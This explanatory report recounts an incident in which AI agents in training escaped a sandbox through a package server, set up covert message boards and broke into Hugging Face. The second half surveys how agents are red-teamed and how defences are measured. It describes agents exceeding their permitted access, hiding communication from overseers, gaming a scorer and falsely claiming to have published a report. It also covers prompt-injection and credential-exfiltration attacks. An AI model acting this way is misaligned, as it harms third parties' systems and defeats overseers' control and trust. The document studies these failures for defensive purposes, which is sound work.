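Server-side request forgery is a flaw that lets a caller choose where a server sends requests. The flaw makes the server a confused deputy, which uses its own connection for a caller that has none.

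### From a missing file to administrator access

The behaviour began in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the sandbox blocked internet access. After searching for a long time for a solution, the agent tried to get the files through Artifactory by request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

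On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for Artifactory.

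By 26 May, agents had found a working request forgery, partly by using information on the message board, and had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in how it verified login tokens. Over the next few days, they used that access to run their own code on the server. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

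### The outage and the second escape

Heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator-level account and other signs of compromise, and took the server offline. They brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed the tests on 7 July.

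The repairs worked at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, this time through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. Within a day they had a new message board. (GitLab, writing two weeks before OpenAI's report, describes the token flaw as part of the July escape. OpenAI dates its use to June and lists it among the problems it had blocked by 6 July.)

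### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined credentials like these with flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 production workers, gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours.

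Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data.

On 19 July, after agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, an OpenAI security tool detected unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in, and this overlap linked the two investigations. By then, more than eleven days had passed since the agents first got past the rebuilt server.

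### Classifying the failures

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, the package server.

The policy allowed agents to contact Artifactory, so its flaws made it a vulnerable permitted surface. The requests it then sent to outside addresses took an alternative path, because they came from the server and did not pass through the sandbox's controls. The token flaw was also an incorrect implementation of Artifactory's own access rules, because the server was supposed to verify a token's signature but accepted a forged one.

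OpenAI also meant to keep the runs isolated from one another, but the shared credential implemented this rule incorrectly. Artifactory would have had to enforce the rule, but it received the same credential from many runs, so it could not use the credential to tell them apart. The credential also gave the agents their starting point for obtaining administrator access.

Separate credentials might not have stopped the agents from communicating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, as they understand it, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep users from communicating. The July message board used only the permissions needed to install packages.

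The message boards had no software flaw, but they were vulnerable because the agents could use their legitimate write access for something its designers had not considered. Similarly, Anthropic's API let Cowork upload files to a stranger's account. Blocking one form of writing didn't end the communication. The agents had left messages in files in May, and in July they put them in folder names.

The missed alerts do not belong to any of the three kinds, because an alert does not allow or block anything. OpenAI failed to respond to them, much as the agent frameworks logged a model's warnings and carried on. It had evidence of forbidden internet access in May, of a misused server in June and of an administrator-level compromise on 5 July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises this failure to respond, which explains well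 why the activity lasted so long. But stopping the June run would have left the server's other flaws in place for the next run.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Nobody had told the agents to attack Artifactory or Hugging Face. Many of them had a task they could not complete. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

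(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task may be hard rather than impossible, and hard tasks also keep agents working longer. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so difficulty and time both contributed to agents joining. Wijk and colleagues report the ExploitGym team's estimate that roughly 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because agents got some of the correct answers by other means. OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent got its answer.

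#### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main July message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of these had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

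Wijk and colleagues' findings support OpenAI's view that impossible tasks caused much of the behaviour, but differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a general method for calculating the correct answers. They didn't rely on it because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. In fact, they could have received full marks by submitting the answers, without involving Hugging Face.

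The prompts told the agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This is further evidence against relying on a prompt to constrain agents, especially when breaking its rule looks like the only way to succeed.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, and the investigation did not examine the security of the environment or OpenAI's fixes. The findings therefore do not confirm OpenAI's account of the May events or show whether its fixes work. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and they found errors in its analysis.

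#### Testing with impossible tasks

If a task has no legitimate solution, an agent can score well only by breaking the rules. A benchmark with many such tasks therefore becomes an unplanned test of the sandbox. In this case, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days.

In its later review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that these attempts had sometimes earned a reward. In one example, a task required a social media post to show a particular time, but the interface had no function for setting it. The agent gained full control of its machine to change the time and received credit.

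The obvious precaution is to confirm that each task has a solution, which Anthropic also recommended after its own incidents. The May cases show that testers need to do this inside the sandbox with the restrictions on, because the spreadsheet task was an ordinary one until the network block made its files unavailable. Even experts can struggle to tell whether it is possible to exploit a given vulnerability, so some impossible tasks will probably remain. Testers could give credit for a well-supported conclusion that a task cannot be done, but a model might then give up too soon on tasks that are merely difficult.

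Better tasks would give agents less reason to cross the boundary, but it would still be needed, since 7% of the tasks that agents discussed had known solutions. Better instructions would also help without removing the need for it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and harness from its products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But if even one in a hundred of 1,200 agents attacked, that would be 12 agents, and one agent's discovery can be enough for all of them if they can share it.

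### Why the first repairs did not close the gap

The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed particular ways of controlling the server. They did not change N(server), the set of addresses the server could contact, so any other flaw that let agents control the server would restore their access to those addresses. Several more flaws remained. Willison noted that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. On 13 July, agents regained administrator access through another type of flaw, unsafe deserialisation, in which a program turns stored data back into working objects without first checking that this is safe.

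This resembles the three rounds of repairs to Claude Code, except that some of OpenAI's agents ran on a model it had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made this use of Artifactory easier for the model to find.

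The leaders responsible for detection and response were also unaware of the message board's significance, so the responders repaired a compromised server while the agents kept sharing discoveries. A shared server can also carry a compromise from one run to the next. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage and used it to become administrators.

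### What OpenAI changed in the network

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment. It required each workload to run in a small virtual machine, cut the environment's access to Artifactory and then removed Artifactory from it. It also greatly reduced connections to WebCache. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload had used WebCache, along with exposed credentials, to set up a relay on Hugging Face.

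OpenAI's longer-term rules prohibit high-risk workloads from having direct or transitive internet access. Under the old policy, an agent could comply by having no outside connection of its own. The longer-term rules also cover any connection it could reach through another service, so OpenAI now has to limit R as well as N(agent), in the notation above.

High-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content if a workflow needs it. This service has to be more restricted than Artifactory was, or it could become another route to the internet. OpenAI permits live fetching only for workloads that are not high-risk, case by case. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge the result.

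The new design has separate network controls around the sandbox and the whole cluster. It also prevents workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The second layer of controls adds protection only if it does not allow the same exceptions as the first. If both layers had allowed traffic to Artifactory and let Artifactory contact the internet, the agents could have used the same route through both.

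GitLab recommends a less drastic change for organisations that keep a package proxy. The proxy should be able to contact only the registries it serves, and build machines should not be able to reach its administrative functions. This makes N(server) much smaller but does not empty it, so an attacker who controls the proxy might still upload data to a public registry.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and plans continuous automated attacks on its own environments. It says the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An earlier alert alone might not have helped, because people investigated the 27 June alert and let the run continue. The new response rule may therefore matter more, since teams are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is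 false.

### An unforeseen flaw or a design error

OpenAI attributes the escape to previously unknown vulnerabilities, unexpected cooperation between agents and indirect network paths. It says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

Many security specialists blame the design of the test environment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that the environment was not truly sealed because it had access to a package service. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) says that letting every agent reach a shared component with network access is a classic isolation failure. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says such tests should run in an environment with no internet connection.

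Both accounts are partly right. OpenAI could not have known about each flaw in advance. But an engineer can expect a large piece of server software to contain some unknown flaw, and these tests existed to measure how well models find and exploit such flaws. Calling the problem unforeseen is reasonable for early May but much less so for 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests. By then, agents had reached the internet through the server and had taken over the server itself. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

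On 19 July, agents also used a publicly known vulnerability in the Linux kernel to break out of an Artifactory container and take control of its host machine. An agent had already gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July. The sandboxes themselves now seem to have been part of the problem, although an early report in The Stack had concluded otherwise from OpenAI's first disclosures.

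OpenAI's remedies support the critics. The company removed the server and banned indirect internet access, which goes well beyond correcting the flaws. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that it is impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do. That is a good reason to remove connections as well as flaws. In July, a package server with no internet connection would have closed the route the agents used. This may not be enough for future agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

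Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack how the agents could have got software without the proxy. An agent would request a package from a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would place it in a read-only location. This would remove both the server's internet connection and the agents' ability to write to it, although the request channel would need protection too. Handling requests this way would be slow with tens of thousands of agents. A tester could stock the location in advance, but would have to predict every package the tasks require, since a missing one could create another impossible task.

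## What adversarial testing shows about each kind of failure

A test can reveal a failure only if it exercises the part of the system that fails, so incorrect implementations, alternative paths and vulnerable permitted surfaces need different tests.

### Forbidden requests at the enforcement point

An incorrect implementation is the easiest of these failures to test for, because the tester can work from the written rules. For each one, they request something it forbids and confirm that the enforcement point refuses. They have to do this in every mode, because Gemini CLI stopped enforcing its rules only in unattended use. They also have to repeat it after changes, because Docker's rule stopped working only when a kit had a new destination.

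*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a benchmark that includes such tests for coding agents working under a security policy. Before an agent starts, the benchmark runs probes in its sandbox. Some probes attempt what each restriction forbids, and others try to get round the restriction, for example by starting a second program. The rest perform permitted operations, which must succeed, because a sandbox with no working network would pass every test that forbidden connections are blocked. If a required probe fails, the benchmark discards the sandbox and sets up a new one.

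Hand-written requests cover only the mistakes that somebody has thought of. Fuzzing uses a program to generate large numbers of unusual inputs, but the tester needs a way to recognise a wrong decision. One way, used in ParseGap, is to run each shell command in isolation and compare its effects with the check's decision. (ShellSieve similarly ran commands to find gaps in denylists.) The comparison misses effects that the test machine doesn't record. It also can't reveal that the rule itself is wrong, as with the rule in *NOMOS* that banned payment requests for overdue bills.

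### A forbidden outcome as the goal

Nobody can list in advance the requests that would expose an unknown path, so the tester is told to bring about an outcome that the policy forbids, such as a change to a particular file outside the project, by any available route.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) automates this kind of search. In each scenario, the attacking model receives a harmful objective and may write either the user's messages or a passage in outside content that the target agent will read. It tries an attack, receives feedback from the run and revises the attack. A judge uses the record of the run and the final state of the environment to decide whether the attack worked. A separate evaluation tests whether what the attacker learned carries over to new cases, allowing only one attempt at each.

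An action that avoids the enforcement point leaves nothing in that component's log, so the tester has to compare files before and after the run, record which programs started and check what arrived at servers they control. These checks should continue after the agent has finished. In the Antigravity escape that used an editor task, for example, the harmful program ran only when the developer reopened the project.

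Adversarial testing misses any route the attacker doesn't find and any effect that nobody records. It can also miss the real weakness if the test limits what the attacker may write. For example, an attacker who can only alter a web page will not discover that a plugin can call a forbidden tool directly.

### An inventory of each allowed service

To test the tools and services an agent is allowed to use, the tester needs to know what each one can do. *X-AgentRed* (2026) gets this information from tool descriptions. A model records each tool's effects, possible harms and required conditions, and links the 914 tools into a graph with 29,367 connections. The system starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and works backwards to find sequences of calls that lead to that tool. It then tries these sequences on the target agent, adapting its prompts to the agent's replies until harm occurs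 or the turns run out.

An administrator could make a similar inventory for a network allowlist. That inventory would have included the file uploads in Anthropic's API and the internet connection of OpenAI's package server.

However, descriptions leave out flaws and unplanned uses. A package server's manual is unlikely to mention that agents can exchange messages through folder names, so the tester also has to attack the service itself. The inventory can also go out of date because, as Anthropic points out, a hosted tool can change at any time after a company has approved it. Anthropic recommends testing any tool that isn't in its reviewed directory on fake data first.

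### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A test that includes the model has to be repeated, because the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier results, the success rate was 5–6%.

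If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 100, this gives 9.5%, well above the reported figure. Rounding alone could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.5%.

The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose 7% of the test cases are vulnerable, with a 1.43% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are immune. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds in only about 5.3% of cases, because every attempt on an immune case fails. Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better on later attempts. The published figures don't show how much each effect contributes.

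According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, an older model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, and rounding cannot explain the difference. A tester therefore has to measure the risk from a persistent attacker rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

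Rates for different numbers of attempts are not comparable either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares four developers, of which only Anthropic showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. The 31% in the headline, like any rate measured in one setting with one set of safeguards, may not apply in another.

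### No successes in 300 runs

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The bound is therefore about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 runs without a success. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

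The bound applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. If the 300 runs are ten attacks repeated 30 times each, they give good evidence about those ten and very little about an eleventh. Repetition is even less useful in a direct test of a deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same request, so the tester should vary the request.

### Anthropic's phishing exercise

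In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested an attack that arrived through the user. In a controlled exercise, the researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request for help that included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and when Anthropic repeated it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

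The 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds in general. This result and the 0.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark can both be accurate because they come from different attacks.

Anthropic's defences in the model use the user's intent to tell legitimate instructions from injected ones. Here the user had entered the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would stop this kind of attack. A network rule can block the outside address no matter who wrote the instruction, and a file restriction can keep the agent from reaching the credentials. The file restriction is stronger because the attack on Claude Cowork showed that data can leave through an approved address.

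### Attempts, claims and effects

Two tests that report an attack success rate can count different things. *HarmBench* (2024), an early benchmark of harmful requests, counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. This separates the model's willingness from its skill, which makes sense in a test of the model. But under the same rule, a test of enforcement would count a failure whenever an agent requested a forbidden deletion, even if the check blocked it.

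*LITMUS* (2026) scores the agent's words separately from changes in the operating system. Its attack success rate counts only confirmed changes, including those made by an agent that said it had refused. Cartagena and Teixeira also observed this mismatch between words and actions. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) also requires the effect to be on the chosen target. Its deletion test specifies a file before the run and checks afterwards whether that file is gone, so deleting another temporary file doesn't count.

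Scoring by the text of the answer can produce mostly false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test harness that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Write π for the share of attempts that really succeed, η for the chance that the scorer flags a real success, and φ for the chance that it flags a harmless response. The share of reported successes that are real is:

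πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

According to the paper, common pattern-matching scorers detect about 90% of successful attempts (η ≈ 0.9) but also count about 30% of failed attempts as successes (φ ≈ 0.3). If 1% of attempts succeed, only about 3% of the reported successes are real. Reducing φ to 0.001, perhaps by checking whether each attempt had an actual effect, would raise that share to about 90%.

### Where Agent Defenses Fail

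A defence can also score well by blocking everything. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* with a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a report to an approved service. In some attacks, injected text told the agent to send a secret to the same service.

The study compared five configurations. A guard checked each proposed tool call, but for uploads it checked only the destination. A sandbox cut off the network and protected certain files. A mediator outside the sandbox could deliver uploads that the guard had approved. The last configuration also refused any upload that contained a complete line from the file of secrets. Each task ran twice in each configuration, for 110 runs in a pilot and 300 in a larger set.

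Singh and Srinivasa put a new marker in the secrets file for every run. They counted harm if the marker reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the forbidden server, or if a protected file changed. They checked this using the servers' records and the saved files rather than the defences' own logs.

| Configuration | Harmful attacks, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harmful attacks, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
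|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox had the best results on the harm measures, but it stopped every ordinary task that needed the network. The mediator restored those tasks but also delivered secrets, because the approved service was vulnerable. The content check was perfect in the pilot. In the larger set, it failed in both runs of one task because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of the line that contained it.

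The zeros are also weaker evidence than they appear. Half of the pilot's attack runs did no harm without any defence, so not every harmless run can be attributed to a defence. The upper 95% bounds on the true rate are about 19% for 0 of 14 and 8% for 0 of 36. The 36 runs come from 18 tasks, each run twice, and if the second run only repeated the first, the bound would be about 15%. The study used a single small model and attacks that did not adapt.

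#### What the scoring and the logs missed

In a further 72 runs, the scoring program missed three secrets that had leaked in encoded form. Two of these leaks were in the configuration with only the guard. When Singh and Srinivasa decoded the uploads, the count of harmful attacks in that configuration rose from two to four out of six.

Another 80 runs used NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox and SafeAgents, a guard that can consult a language model as a judge. In 12 of these runs the judge returned no usable verdict, so the guard blocked the action as a precaution. Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored instead of counting them as successful defences. Replays suggested that the judge had run out of space for its answer.

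In the logs for the two main sets, a refusal labelled "sandbox" could come from a check in the harness before the request reached the sandbox, so the label did not prove that the sandbox itself worked. In a later test, a strict content rule rejected four uploads, and each time the agent falsely claimed that it had published the report.

Two of the four rejected uploads were harmless and failed only because of how they represented a line break. A version of the rule that accepted their line-break format let both harmless uploads through and still blocked both attacks. A tester who counted only blocked attacks would have rated the two versions equally.

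### Red Hat's two sandbox layers

In July 2026 Red Hat published a comparison of two kinds of sandbox for AI agents. One was OpenShell, which filters network traffic and restricts what programs can do. The other was Red Hat's own OpenShift sandboxed containers, which put each workload in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. Red Hat deployed the same coding agent with each sandbox alone and with both together, and tried two attacks.

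| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables, including keys, to an outside server | Data sent | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use a Linux kernel flaw to affect other containers | Contained | Succeeded | Contained |

Red Hat ran the attack commands directly, without a model, so its tests show whether each layer stops an action but not how often an agent would attempt it. It measured the effects by recording what reached the attacker's server and by starting a fresh container to see whether the kernel attack had changed a file there.

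The comparison supports using both layers against these two attacks, but a single layer could not, by design, address either one. Neither attack sent data to a permitted address, which would have tested a weakness that both layers might share. The value of a second layer depends on which attacks the first one misses. In the scored runs of Singh and Srinivasa's test of SafeAgents and OpenShell, adding the guard to the sandbox did not reduce harm further.

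### What a strict policy costs

Davidovich and colleagues used Boundary-Bench to measure how much ordinary work a policy prevents. They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy gave the agent full control of its machine, and the middle one removed administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to 205 domains and the harness vendor's service, and made most of the file system read-only.

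Every combination completed fewer tasks under the strictest policy than under the loosest, with losses ranging from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. Without those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Faulty scoring made some results too low and others too high. On one task, the scoring program checked for the finished tool only in locations that suited an administrator, and correcting this raised success under the strict policy from 0% to 80.6%. On another, 13 runs passed although the policy blocked the data they needed, because the scoring program checked only whether the agents had submitted the right number.

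Agents seldom gave up when the policy blocked them. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the policy, early stops rose from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. In a closer study of two tasks, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds such as building tools from source. Agents doing ordinary work under a strict policy therefore test its limits to some extent, even without an attacker.

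Counts of blocked actions are hard to interpret. Under the strictest policy, only 2,051 of 3,204 runs had complete records, and 675 of those contained at least one blocked action. Even if an incomplete record shows no blocked actions, some may have occurred. Of the 5,800 blocked actions, 5,250 were network requests. Many of these were repeats, and an installer's automatic retry looks the same as an agent's deliberate one. An agent may also never test a restriction, which is why the benchmark needs its probes.

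Davidovich and colleagues say they measured the policy's cost, not its effectiveness as security. The 205 permitted domains include GitHub and public package registries, so even the strictest policy allows a wide range of network access.

### Searching for attacks automatically

In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated both test construction and the search for attacks. Their system generates each scenario from an ordinary task, a set of files and services, and a safety rule that the agent does not see. It accepts a scenario only if the scenario runs and the scoring program correctly separates a known safe outcome from a known unsafe one. This produced 10,513 scenarios in 50 fields, with a median of 97 tool calls per scenario.

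The attacker changes what the agent encounters, such as files, instructions, tools or stored memories, while the task and the safety rule stay fixed. After each run, the attacker uses the resulting score to choose the next changes. It archives successful combinations and builds on them. An attack counts only if both the scoring program and a second judge, the model GLM-5.2, confirm it.

Across 15 agents and five models, 85.0% of attacks succeeded by this standard. The rate was 59.2% for agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and 94.7% for those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Changing the whole environment outperformed changing the instructions alone by only 1.8–2.7 percentage points in the simplest scenarios, but by more than 17 points in the most complex ones.

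Short tests would miss many of these failures. The agent typically read the altered material 23% of the way through its run and took its first unsafe action at 64%, a median of 37 actions later. In some cases, a tool kept its name while its destination changed, much as Docker's kits did.

The 85.0% figure is not an estimate of everyday risk, because the attacker could make repeated attempts with feedback and had more control over the agent's surroundings than most real attackers would. The judge, GLM-5.2, was also one of the five target models, so it was not fully independent. Because the safety rule was used for scoring, the result mainly shows how agents behave and gives little evidence about whether an enforcement point would have stopped them.

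The success rate still depended on the agent software. With Opus 4.8, it ranged from 38.2% for Aider to 65.4% for Copilot CLI and Kilo, although Aider also completed fewer ordinary tasks. A company that changes its agent software should therefore repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same model.

### OpenAI's plan for continuous testing

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was developing tools that would let its own models regularly test the security of its research environments. The models will look for vulnerabilities across software, supporting services and configuration, because testing each part alone can miss vulnerabilities that arise from how the parts combine. OpenAI's existing security teams are doing the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards more autonomous, continuous attacks. Automated probes will also check whether its controls work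 as intended. The plan does not specify how often the tests will run or what they will cost.

Frequent testing has a clear advantage when configurations change or when nobody knows that a configuration is wrong, as in Irregular's test environments. Models can also try many combinations of small flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

The computing need not be expensive. The figures that Davidovich and colleagues publish add up to about $10,300 of model use for all 9,612 scored runs. The human work is harder to automate. The researchers had to write new solutions for 32 tasks and repair five scoring programs before they could interpret the results, and a security team also has to confirm and fix the problems its tests find. Model providers' safety filters can also interfere with the tests. They intervened in 98 of the benchmark's runs and ended 73, so a tester who overlooked them might conclude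 that the policy had stopped an attack when the provider had.

A more serious problem is that an agent told to break a boundary becomes a real attacker if it succeeds. In tests at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI, agents reached other people's systems without anyone giving them that goal. The system under test can also take over the tester, as Pasquini and colleagues found with penetration-testing agents. Their method needed no explicit injected instructions, so filtering for them would not have helped. Even a record of a test can be dangerous if agents can read it. When Anthropic's staff shared the phishing prompt in Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the company added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

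Open-ended attacks are safer to run on a copy of the system, with fake secrets and servers that the tester controls. But a copy may lack the setting or background service that causes the failure, such as Docker on a developer's computer. The live system therefore needs tests too, though these can be limited to harmless probes, such as trying to open a forbidden connection.

### Repairing one finding at a time

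Continuous testing may produce only a faster series of small repairs. Novee kept finding new ways into Claude Code's workflow after each fix, and OpenAI's agents found another route to the internet two days after the company repaired its package server. Fewer findings would not prove that the design had improved, because the tester might have run out of ideas.

This is a sound objection to measuring security by the number of repaired flaws, but a weaker one to testing itself. A finding can also show which part of the design to change, as the escapes through OpenAI's package server eventually did. Later tests can check that the route stays closed.

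Changes of this kind usually disrupt more ordinary work than a small repair does. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger set, cutting off the network prevented all the observed harm but also half of the ordinary work. A team that repeats its tests should therefore include ordinary tasks each time, to see which ones a redesign has broken.
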